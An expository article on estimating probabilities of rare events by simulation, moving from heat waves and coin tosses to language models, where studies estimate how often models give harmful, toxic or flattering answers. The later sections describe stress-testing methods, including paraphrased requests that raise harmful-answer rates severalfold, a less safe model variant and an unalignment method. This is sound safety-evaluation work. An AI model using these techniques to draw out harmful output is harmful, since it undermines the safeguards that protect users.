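Dematteis and colleagues simulated a million seas, which is enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁴ to within about 10%. An event with probability 10⁻⁶ may well not occur in any of them. To estimate much smaller probabilities by simulation, we have to make the event happen more often and then correct the estimate for that change.

### The cost of direct sampling

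Direct sampling means running the simulation N times and counting how often the event occurs. If the event has probability p, the count averages Np and varies by about √(Np), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np). A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 occurrences, or about 100 million runs when p = 10⁻⁶.

Direct sampling with too few runs usually gives a rare event an estimated probability of zero. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a test on combined heat and drought in the Pacific Northwest, using an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of a climate model. For the most extreme event, only 2 of 16 batches of direct samples contained even one example. Direct sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average over many repetitions. But 14 of these batches would have given an estimate of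 zero, and the other 2 would probably have given one several times too high.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which the event is common and corrects each draw with a weight. Let P(x) be the true probability of an outcome x, and let Q be another distribution that can produce every outcome belonging to the event. Then

p = Σ P(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)],

where both sums run over the outcomes that belong to the event. The second sum is an average over draws from Q. So we draw N outcomes from Q, give each one in the event the weight P(x)/Q(x), give the others a weight of zero, and average the weights. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the likelihood ratio.

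The best choice of Q is the original distribution conditioned on the event, for which Q(x) = P(x)/p. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer and the variance is zero. We can't use this Q, because calculating the weights requires p, but we can look for a distribution close to it. For an average of independent draws, the conditioning principle shows that exponential tilting gives one.

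For example, the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If we instead toss the tilted coin, which lands heads 90% of the time, a run with exactly 90 heads has a weight of 0.5¹⁰⁰/(0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰), or 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁶, and each additional head divides the weight by nine. The table shows how many runs of 100 tosses we need with this coin and with three others.

| Chance of heads in the coin we toss | Share of runs with at least 90 heads | Runs needed for 10% accuracy |
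|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.8 | 0.57% | 24,000 |
| 0.9 | 58% | 510 |
| 0.99 | Over 99.999% | 1.1 billion |

The 0.99 coin almost always produces the event, but it is a poor choice because it rarely does so in the way a fair coin would. When a fair coin gives at least 90 heads, it gives exactly 90 in 89% of cases, whereas the 0.99 coin gives exactly 90 only about once in 14 million runs. *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (2020) shows more generally that, under some smoothness assumptions, tilting is asymptotically efficient if the tilted average is on the edge of the event rather than inside it. The number of runs needed then grows more slowly than exponentially with n.

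### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling requires a formula for the likelihood ratio and a good way to alter the system's behaviour. For a model of the atmosphere or a large molecule, we may have neither. Splitting instead simulates the original dynamics and copies the runs that get closer to the rare event.

It needs a reaction coordinate to measure that progress. Suppose we place six thresholds along this coordinate, with the last marking the event, and a run that reaches one threshold has a 10% chance of reaching the next before falling back.

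1. Start 1,000 runs. About 100 reach the first threshold.
2. Save the state of each successful run as it crosses. Start 1,000 new runs from states picked at random from this collection, with fresh randomness. About 100 reach the second threshold.
3. Repeat until some runs reach the sixth threshold.
4. Multiply the six observed fractions, which gives about 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

If the stages are independent and all the saved states at a threshold have the same chance of reaching the next one, the relative error is √(6 × 9/1,000), or 23%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 32,400 partial runs, compared with 100 million full runs for direct sampling. In practice the error is larger, because many copies share ancestors and some saved states are more likely than others to reach the next threshold.

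*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) analyses a version that chooses the thresholds as it goes. The algorithm repeatedly deletes the run that has advanced least, copies one of the others up to the point the deleted run reached, and continues the copy with new random numbers. With 100 runs, each deletion multiplies the estimated probability by 0.99, so reaching 10⁻⁶ takes about 1,375 deletions. The paper proves that the estimate is unbiased for any reaction coordinate and any number of runs, provided the algorithm handles ties correctly.

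The ideal reaction coordinate is the committor, the probability that a run in a given state will reach the event before falling back. Like the ideal Q, it requires already knowing the answer. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues show in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* that fixed thresholds should be consistent with the most likely path to the event, but that even then splitting is often not asymptotically efficient.

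### Changing paths and reweighting populations

Transition path sampling starts from one path that produces the rare event and repeatedly changes it at random. In a "shooting" move, we keep the path up to a randomly chosen point and regenerate the rest. In the simplest version, we accept the new path if it still produces the event and otherwise keep the old one. The method gives many examples of the event but not its probability.

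Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, applies path sampling to a neural network that builds protein structures out of random noise. The method adds a bias V that depends on where the path ends, and accepts a new path with probability min(1, exp(V(old) − V(new))). Weighting the resulting paths by exp(V) recovers the original probabilities. In a simple test with two valleys, the bias raised the share of samples in the region between them from 0.106% to 8.12%. Researchers have also adapted path sampling to language models.

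Cloning simulates many runs at once and applies an exponential tilt in small steps. At the end of each interval, each run gets a weight equal to exp(k × the observable accumulated during the interval), divided by the average of this quantity over all runs. A run with a weight of 2.3 leaves two copies with probability 0.7 and three with probability 0.3, while a run with a weight of 0.4 survives with probability 0.4. The product of the averages from all intervals estimates the average of exp(k × the observable's total), which we need to convert frequencies in the cloned population back into true probabilities.

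In the weighted ensemble method, we divide the range of possible states into bins and give each run a weight, which is its share of the total probability. If a run with weight 0.01 enters an empty bin, we might replace it with ten copies of weight 0.001. In a crowded bin, we might merge two runs with weights 0.03 and 0.01 into one run of weight 0.04, which continues from the first run's state with probability 3/4 and from the second's with probability 1/4. The total weight stays at one, and the weight that arrives in the rare region estimates the probability of reaching it.

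| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | An altered distribution and the likelihood ratio of each run |
| Multilevel splitting | A restartable simulation and a reaction coordinate |
| Transition path sampling | A way to regenerate part of a path, plus a bias or similar device to obtain a probability |
| Cloning | A restartable simulation and an observable to tilt |
| Weighted ensemble | A restartable simulation and bins, usually along a reaction coordinate |

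A simulation is restartable if we can save its state partway through and continue from there more than once, with different results. If the simulation is deterministic but chaotic, a tiny disturbance to each copy is enough to make the results differ.

### Heat waves that a direct simulation would never reach

In *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models*, Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2017) applied cloning to a simplified model of the global atmosphere with about 100,000 variables, held in permanent mid-July conditions. They wanted to know how often the 90-day average temperature in Western Europe reaches extreme values. Every eight days, the algorithm cloned the runs with the hottest recent weather and deleted cooler ones.

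Six experiments, each using about as much computation as 182 simulated years, gave return times (the average wait between events of a given size) of up to one to ten million years. Ragone and colleagues estimate the gain in efficiency at more than a factor of 1,000. An ordinary 1,000-year simulation produced only one 90-day heat wave more than 2 °C above average, while a single cloning experiment with a stronger tilt produced several hundred. On average, these heat waves coincided with unusual warmth in North America and south-eastern Asia and cold in Russia and Greenland.

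The cloned and ordinary simulations agreed for return times between about 10 and 300 years, but there was no direct check for longer ones. *Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models* (2019) adds that seasonal heat waves are too short for rate functions to apply. The algorithm doesn't require long averaging times, but the usual formula for choosing the tilt fails without them.

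In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) directly checked estimates at longer return times by comparing them with 50,000 simulated summers. They used the same atmospheric model to study week-long heat waves in France and the US Midwest. The standard method copies runs that are already hot. This works for a 90-day average, but today's temperature is a poor predictor of a heat wave next week. With 400 runs, the standard method's estimates levelled off at return times of about 100 years, falsely suggesting that heat waves could not get any stronger.

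Lancelin and colleagues instead trained an AI weather emulator on 100 years of the model's output and copied the runs for which it forecast the most heat. With the same number of runs, the estimates were accurate up to return times of 50,000 years. For events with a return time of 10,000 years, the method was generally over 100 times as efficient as direct sampling, although in France the factor by which it reduced the variance peaked at 25 and then fell to about 10. The emulator's own simulations gave the wrong return times even for events that happen once a decade. It was still useful for choosing which runs to copy because the physical model generated every heat wave and the weights corrected for that choice.

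### Why the estimate is usually too low

The levelled-off curve shows a failure that can affect all these methods. Suppose an event can happen by two routes, with probabilities of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. A splitting algorithm with a poor reaction coordinate finds the first route every time, but finds the second in only one repetition out of 1,000 on average, when its estimate jumps to about 10⁻³. The method is unbiased, since its estimates average to the true probability over many repetitions. But in 20 repetitions there is a 98% chance that none finds the second route. All 20 estimates will then be close to 10⁻⁸, with a small apparent error, although the true probability is about 100 times higher.

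Bréhier and colleagues observed a milder version of this "apparent bias". With too few repetitions, different reaction coordinates gave confidence intervals that did not overlap, even though every estimate was unbiased. A poor coordinate can also misrepresent the event itself. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) found the most striking effect in how long the sampled transitions lasted. Path sampling can get stuck in the same way, and Hasyim warns of hidden barriers when the bias ignores a slowly changing part of the system.

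The underlying problem is the same as with the gambler whose stake triples on each head. His average gain is the mean of exp(X) for a random X, called an exponential average, and a few of the largest terms determine any sampled estimate of it. The average over a thousand simulated gamblers would usually be less than a tenth of the true average. An importance sampling estimate is also an exponential average, where X is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

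*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2018) shows that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(D) draws are necessary and sufficient, where D is the relative entropy of the ideal distribution with respect to the one we sample from. For direct sampling, exp(D) is exactly 1/p. For at least 90 heads, exp(D) is about 5 if we sample with the 0.9 coin and about seven million with the 0.99 coin.

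*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) examines what happens with fewer draws. If the tilt is too weak, the sample contains no examples of the event and the estimate is zero. A tilt that is too strong produces plenty of examples, but the estimate is the probability of only the part of the event the sample reached. For example, with 1,000 runs of the 0.99 coin, there is a 93% chance that no run has fewer than 94 heads. The estimate is then almost always below 10⁻²⁰, which is too low by a factor of at least 1,500.

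An error bar can't reveal a shortfall this large, because the weights are non-negative, so the estimated standard error of their average can't exceed the average.

### When the recommended tilt fails

Even the tilt derived from large deviation theory can fail if the event can happen in more than one way. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives cases where the estimator's variance is higher than that of direct sampling, or infinite.

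Suppose we want the probability that 100 tosses of a fair coin give at least 90 heads or at most 10. If we sample a million runs with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, we get half the true probability, with an apparent error of 0.2%. The estimate misses the other half because we would never see a run with 10 or fewer heads. A run with 10 heads would have a weight of about 2 × 10⁶⁰, so the true variance of a single weight is about 10⁴⁴, compared with 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for direct sampling. We can fix this by using the 0.9 coin for half the runs and a 0.1 coin for the other half, and calculating the weights from the mixture. *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* traces this idea to earlier work by John Sadowsky and James Bucklew, who proved that such mixtures are asymptotically efficient.

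Choi and Glynn argue that an estimate can be useful even when its variance is huge. In one of their examples, the average of 20 normal draws, each with mean 0 and variance 1, must be above 1 or below −1.2. The upper side accounts for 99% of the probability. Tilting towards that side gives an estimate accurate to about 10% with about 500 runs, although the true variance of a weight is about 90 million. The lower side contributes almost all of that variance but only 1% of the probability. So an estimate with a large theoretical variance can be half the true value or nearly right, and the sample variance looks reassuringly small in both cases.

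### Checking an estimate

We can check an estimate by measuring how much of the total comes from the largest weights. If one run out of 10,000 supplies half the estimate, the sample is too small. A common summary is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For cloning and splitting, we can also count how many of the original runs have surviving descendants. These checks detect uneven sampling only among the routes the method has found, so they can't reveal a route it missed altogether.

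Repeating the calculation with several reaction coordinates, as Bréhier and colleagues recommend, is more informative, because all of them should give the same average. If they disagree, the lower estimates are the most suspect. Where direct sampling is feasible, it can test the less extreme part of the range, as in the heat wave study. That test may not carry over to the more extreme part, because a route that contributes negligibly to 300-year events may account for most million-year events.

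A stable estimate is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. Choi and Glynn propose measuring accuracy by how fast the relative error shrinks as the number of runs grows. In the example with 20 normal draws, the error falls to about 1% and stays there for more than 10²² runs, because the sample contains no averages below −1.2. Calculating in advance how the error will shrink requires knowing every way the event can happen, which in a complex simulation is often what we are trying to find out.

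## Rare outputs of a language model on a fixed prompt

A language model is easier to restart than a climate model, because a partly written response is only a list of tokens. For a fixed prompt, path sampling, importance sampling and the weighted ensemble method all apply to the text the model writes, and researchers tried each on language models in 2026.

### The prefix success probability

We want to estimate the probability p of an event, such as a harmful answer to the prompt. The prefix success probability is the chance of this event given the tokens generated so far. ("Success" means only that the event happens, even if nobody wants it to.) It equals p before the first token and is 0 or 1 once the text is complete. It can rise or fall with each token, but its expected value after the next token always equals its current value. This probability is the committor of the previous section,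 with a partial text in place of a physical state.

Suppose a model opens its answer with "Sure" in one of every 10,000 samples, and 8% of these answers are harmful. After any other opening, the chance of harm is two in a million. The probability p of a harmful answer is then 10⁻⁴ × 0.08 + 2 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁵, and 80% of the harmful answers begin with "Sure".

Given that the event happens, the probability of each next token is its ordinary probability times the ratio of the prefix success probability after the token to the one before it. For "Sure", this is 10⁻⁴ × 0.08/10⁻⁵ = 0.8. Drawing tokens with these adjusted probabilities would be ideal importance sampling, but it requires the prefix success probability of every partial text, so practical methods replace that probability with something easier to measure.

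### Unreadable children's stories

Dorman and colleagues applied path sampling to TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million parameters that learned from simple children's stories. They gave it the opening of a story about a rhinoceros and let it write 100 more tokens. They studied two observables, the logarithm of the completion's probability and a standard readability score:

score = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

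A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. High scores are therefore a harmless example of unwanted behaviour in a model that is supposed to write for children.

After each shooting move, in which the model rewrites the end of the text, the method accepts the new version with probability min(1, exp(k × (new score − old score))), where k is the strength of the tilt. The model's token probabilities cancel out of this rule, so the method needs only the texts and their scores. With k = 1, it accepts a rewrite that lowers the score by 2 about 14% of the time.

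Dorman and colleagues used ten strengths of tilt in each direction, starting each run from the text where the run with the next weaker tilt had ended. They combined the tilted samples with 200,000 direct ones and corrected for the tilts. For comparison, they drew 4.2 million completions directly, which took about as many generated tokens as the first method (some 400 million for each observable).

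Direct sampling produced few or no examples of many scores in the tails. The tilted samples covered these scores and gave estimates of probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could measure. Both distributions were strongly non-Gaussian, which Dorman and colleagues attribute to the dependence between successive tokens.

### Repetition as a cheap route

Many of the most extreme completions were highly repetitive, rather than full of the long sentences and difficult words we might expect in an unreadable story. In one, the rhinoceros has a friend whose name begins "Trurururu", and the text soon just repeats "ru" over and over.

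The formula explains why this raises the score. Eighty words of simple text, with four characters per word and ten words per sentence, score 2.4. Replacing the second half with one unbroken word of 50 "ru"s raises the score to about 13.

Once the loop has begun, each repetition also lowers the output's probability only slightly. Suppose the model gives each further "ru" a probability of 0.95. Fifty of them then have a probability of 0.08, whereas 50 ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.3 each have a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. Any particular ordinary continuation is therefore much less likely than the loop. Most outputs are ordinary only because there are so many ordinary continuations, and the loop is rare because the model seldom starts it.

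Among ordinary completions, those with higher readability scores tend to be slightly less probable. Yet many of the most extreme scores come from strings that are quite likely under the model, whereas extrapolating this trend would predict very improbable ones. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to simple patterns outside the range of its training data. They also propose counting repeated tokens as an early warning, since this works before the text is finished.

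The same loops make the sampling difficult. Once a strongly tilted chain reaches a loop, almost every rewrite shortens the loop and lowers the score, so the method rejects the rewrite. Such chains often got stuck, and the researchers capped the score at 15 to reduce the problem. They also discarded all samples from any tilt at which parallel chains disagreed too much, but this check can't detect a type of text that every chain missed. Openings are especially hard to explore, because changing an early token means rewriting nearly everything after it.

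Some of the tail estimates had not converged. When Dorman and colleagues compared estimates from the full chains with those from the first halves, a few differed by almost as much as the estimates themselves. They conclude that these values are probably of the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially. For one of four other prompts, tilting reached no farther into the lower tail than direct sampling did.

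Path sampling also needs an observable that changes gradually. A verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" is the same for all harmless texts, however close they are to being harmful, so it cannot guide a chain towards harmful ones. Dorman and colleagues suggest tilting towards a graded substitute, such as the number of words that hint at unsafe content.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1 and compared them with the answer from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

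| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models by harmfulness can depend on the number of samples per request. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more of them.

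If the automated judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer among their 10,000 answers, even if the model always refused. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is better than this, since only 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, their rate on this model's answers could be at most about 2 in 100,000. False alarms alone could explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B only if they were about seven times as frequent. That is possible, because models word their refusals differently, but most of the increase is probably real.

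### Importance sampling with a modified copy

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They drew answers from a modified copy of the model that refuses less often, and used likelihood ratios to correct for the change.

The likelihood ratio of an answer is a product over all its tokens, so small differences add up in the exponent. If the copy differs from the ideal distribution by a relative entropy of 0.05 per token, the total over 200 tokens is 10. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, an accurate estimate would then need about exp(10) ≈ 22,000 answers. Angell and colleagues therefore used a tenth of the requests to choose a copy close to the ideal distribution. This would be harder for models that write out their reasoning before answering, which the study did not include, because their texts are longer.

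With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. The paper reports a 10- to 20-fold saving. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to innocent but leading questions. It helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

This comparison covers only moderately rare events. It leaves out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, so all the reference values are at least 10⁻⁴. Even a reference value of 10⁻³ is based on only ten harmful answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

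The paper nevertheless lists much smaller estimates, including 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. Direct sampling would need about 2 × 10¹¹ answers, on average, to find one example. At the mid-2025 rate, ChatGPT users would take about 80 days to send that many messages.

There are good reasons to doubt such an estimate. If the original model can produce harmful answers in a way that the copy rarely uses, the estimate will usually be far too low. The judge's errors also affect the result, because the method estimates the probability that the judge flags an answer. If the judge flagged one ordinary refusal in a million, this probability would be at least about 10⁻⁶, or 200,000 times the estimate. Sampling from the copy would be unlikely to reveal these errors, because the copy seldom refuses.

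For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate is exactly zero, which can't be right because the model gives every string a positive probability. Both values are better read as "too rare for this sample to measure".

### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues had another language model paraphrase 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The paraphrases often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For the Phi-4 request above, the highest estimate among the 25 paraphrases was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times the estimate for the original request.

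That factor is unreliable because its denominator is the doubtful 5.0 × 10⁻¹². Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to exaggerate the change. But direct sampling confirmed that wording has a large effect. For 100 of the requests, the researchers sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to its worst paraphrase. With the paraphrase, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

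A probability for a fixed prompt therefore applies only to that exact wording. Even an accurate estimate could miss most of the risk from people who ask for the same thing in slightly different ways.

### Copying promising beginnings

Liu and colleagues apply the weighted ensemble method to partial texts, using the original model to generate every token, so they don't need a modified copy. At regular checkpoints, the algorithm sorts the partial texts into bins and gives each occupied bin about the same number of copies. Within a bin, it picks texts to copy in proportion to their weights, and divides the bin's total weight equally among the copies.

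The prefix success probability gives a short proof that the estimate is unbiased. The proof uses the sum S of the partial texts' weights, each multiplied by that text's prefix success probability.

1. At the start, the weights add up to one and every text is empty, so S = p.
2. When the model adds tokens, each prefix success probability stays the same on average, and so does S.
3. Suppose a text has weight w, and its bin has total weight W and receives n copies. The text gets nw/W of them on average, each with weight W/n, so the expected weight of its copies is w. Copying therefore also leaves S unchanged on average.
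4. At the end, each prefix success probability is 0 or 1, so S is the total weight of the texts that ended in the event, which is the estimate.

The proof works for any choice of bins, but the accuracy depends on that choice. Grouping texts with similar prefix success probabilities is best, because copying one instead of another then hardly changes S.

Liu and colleagues first group the texts by the similarity of the model's activations, which may carry information about what comes next. At a later checkpoint, they switch to grouping the texts by their score so far, for example from a classifier that detects toxic language. They don't use the score from the start because a story that will turn toxic later may begin like any other.

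They tested this on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, a larger model related to Dorman's. For one prompt, about a million direct samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The table compares methods that were each allowed 14,336 samples per run. The gain is the number of direct samples that would give the same accuracy, divided by 14,336. The values for direct sampling and importance sampling come from applying the paper's formula to its data.

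| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, best choice of activations | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, another choice of activations | 1.19 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Importance sampling as in Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.7 | 0.6 |

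The best gain was only about a factor of two, and poor bins made the method worse than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues tried many combinations of activations and switching points, so the best one may have come out ahead partly by luck. Even with the best combination, the standard deviation of a single run was larger than the probability being estimated. However, only about 3% of runs with that combination gave an estimate of zero, while direct sampling with the same budget would do so about 84% of the time.

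The paper also ranks the methods by how close their mean estimates are to the reference, with errors as low as 1%. This ranking means little, because the reference is based on about 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by 28%.

The researchers tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs per method. In the three categories of their main comparison, the estimates that used activations differed from the direct reference by 14% to 26%, and were closer to it than those from importance sampling. But these events were not very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, as in the story test, the weighted ensemble was more precise than direct sampling with the same budget only in the rarest category, where it reduced the spread from about 0.16 to 0.07 percentage points.

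The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. In another story test, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The weighted ensemble with activations gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference from the old samples. Importance sampling gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the reference, because its samples concentrated on texts that met the original definition.

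### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In a forum report, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri describe a method without this guarantee of unbiasedness. (A rollout is one sampled response.) They blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant in varying proportions. Blends close to the variant comply with harmful requests often enough to measure. The logarithm of the compliance rate is roughly linear in the blending proportion, so they fit a line and extend it to the original model.

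The factor of 30 applies to sorting requests by how likely the model is to comply, not to estimating those probabilities accurately. Pernice and Aranguri took requests with which the model never complied in 100 tries, and divided them into those with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 tries and those with none. They then tested how well each method's estimates separated the two groups. The new method did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many responses. This test depends only on the order of the estimates, so the result would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too low.

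The comparison with importance sampling is also less favourable to the new method than it looks, because Pernice and Aranguri sampled from the less safe variant without tuning it, whereas Angell and colleagues first tuned their copy to reduce the variance. The straight line is an empirical pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold in other settings. For instance, if the original model's few harmful answers arise in a way that is uncommon in the blends, the extended line could miss them and give too low a probability.

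A more recent method, Iterative Unalignment (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), also uses a modified copy of the model. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method adjusts the model's parameters to make the rare event more common, then corrects for this change with importance weights.

### How rare an event the tests could check

The table gives the smallest probabilities that direct samples could check in each study, however small the published estimates are.

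| Study | Parameters | Access needed | Rarest events checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorman and colleagues | 8 million | Ability to continue a partial text, and a graded score | About 10⁻⁶, with few direct examples |
| Liu and colleagues, stories | 33 million | Activations, or only a score with less accuracy | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Liu and colleagues, harmful requests to Llama | 8 billion | The same | About 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
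| Angell and colleagues | 1 to 14 billion | Full access to the model's parameters | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Pernice and Aranguri | 4 billion | Token scores of the model and a less safe variant | About 10⁻⁵, for sorting only |

The rarest events whose probabilities have been checked directly come from the smallest models, which write children's stories. For harmful answers from models with billions of parameters, the evidence that the estimated probabilities are accurate extends only down to about one in 10,000.

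Large developers could extend these checks for at least a few prompts. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% takes 100 million direct samples, or 2 × 10¹⁰ tokens if each answer has 200. Dorman and colleagues cite roughly 10¹⁵ tokens a month for Google's Gemini in 2025, and at that rate the sampling would take about a minute. The judge would also have to evaluate all 100 million answers and wrongly flag far fewer than one in a million.

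## Rare inputs that trigger a language model failure

If a language model always picks the top-scoring token, each prompt has only one answer, so the only randomness is in which prompt the model receives. Wu and Hilton (2025) study this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their problem, low probability estimation, is to estimate the probability that an input drawn from a given distribution produces an output with a given property, even if direct sampling would almost never find such an input.

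### A test with known answers

In Wu and Hilton's version, the rare event is that the model gives one particular token, the target, the highest score as the next token. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and defined eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, or the words "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. In each distribution, the tokens of an input are independent of each other.

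To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, usually 256 per distribution, and gave each estimation method about 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, direct sampling would have about a 1 in 2 chance of finding an example of one of the most common targets, but only about a 1 in 15,000 chance for one of the rarest.

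### Searching for triggering inputs

Two of their methods use importance sampling, this time drawing the inputs from an altered distribution. The simpler one tilts the token distribution at each position separately. It estimates how much each token at that position would raise the target's score on average, then multiplies the token's probability by exp(increase/T), so a smaller T gives a stronger tilt. The tokens remain independent, so the likelihood ratio is easy to calculate.

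This method can miss inputs that score high only because of a combination of tokens. Suppose the target's score is high only when the last two tokens are the same, and each is equally likely to be any of 100 tokens. One input in 100 has a high score, but no token raises the score more than any other on average, so the method has no basis for favouring any of them.

The other method tilts the distribution over whole inputs, weighting each input's probability by exp(target's score/T). It explores the tilted distribution with a random walk that changes one token at a time. The rule for proposing changes comes from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). This method can find combinations of tokens, but the walk may take a long time to reach them.

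Both methods give an estimate of zero unless they find at least one input that triggers the target. The search can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

### Recombining activations

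Wu and Hilton instead fit a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extend it to the rare event. Their main method of this kind, quadratic logit decomposition (a logit is a token's score), has four steps.

1. Run the model on n random inputs. For each one, record the last activation, a vector of 512 numbers that determines the scores of all the tokens.
2. Rescale these vectors so that their components all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other.
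3. Choose a direction, and split each vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs. The estimate is the fraction of these n² combinations for which the target has the top score.

For example, suppose b is also a single number, and four inputs give the pairs (a, b) = (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The target wins if a + b is at least 3. None of the four inputs reaches 3, so direct sampling gives an estimate of zero. But one of the 16 ways to pair an a with a b, a = 2 with b = 2, gives 4, so the recombined estimate is 1/16.

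This estimate is correct if a and b are independent, since each equals 2 a quarter of the time. But if the model can only produce the four observed pairs, the true probability is zero, because b is always 0 when a is 2. In both cases, a and b are uncorrelated. The rescaling in step 2 guarantees only this, while the method requires independence, which is a stronger condition.

With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but sorting the values of a avoids checking them one by one. How much the method helps depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the event. Wu and Hilton calculate this for two independent Gaussian numbers. For an event with probability 10⁻⁸, the method needs roughly 10,000 samples if a and b contribute equally, 28,000 if b counts twice as much as a, and 100 million if only a matters, which is no better than direct sampling.

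They therefore choose the direction of the shortest rescaled vector for which the model outputs the target. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely of all the vectors that produce the event, just as the instanton is the most likely of all the initial sea states that produce a rogue wave.

Giving the method many more samples improved its estimates only up to a point, and they remained worse than those from importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the limit comes from the independence assumption, since extra samples would eventually have removed the error caused by an uneven split.

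### Splitting in activation space

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues first applied multilevel splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They estimated how often small random changes to an image make a classifier give the wrong label. They measured progress toward failure as the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the right one. The algorithm would run forever on a network that never fails, so they stopped it once the estimated probability of failure fell below a chosen threshold.

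An image can change gradually, but a token can only be replaced with a different one. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore apply splitting to activations instead of inputs. They measure progress as the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The algorithm starts with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs. At each level, it copies the vectors that are further along, as usual, then moves every vector through 900 small random steps without letting it fall back below that level.

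The random steps require a formula for how likely each activation vector is. Parulekar and Liu treat the 512 rescaled components as independent and give each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This distribution looks like a bell curve near the centre but has power-law tails. The chance that a component exceeds 10 is 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ under this distribution and about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ under a standard Gaussian.

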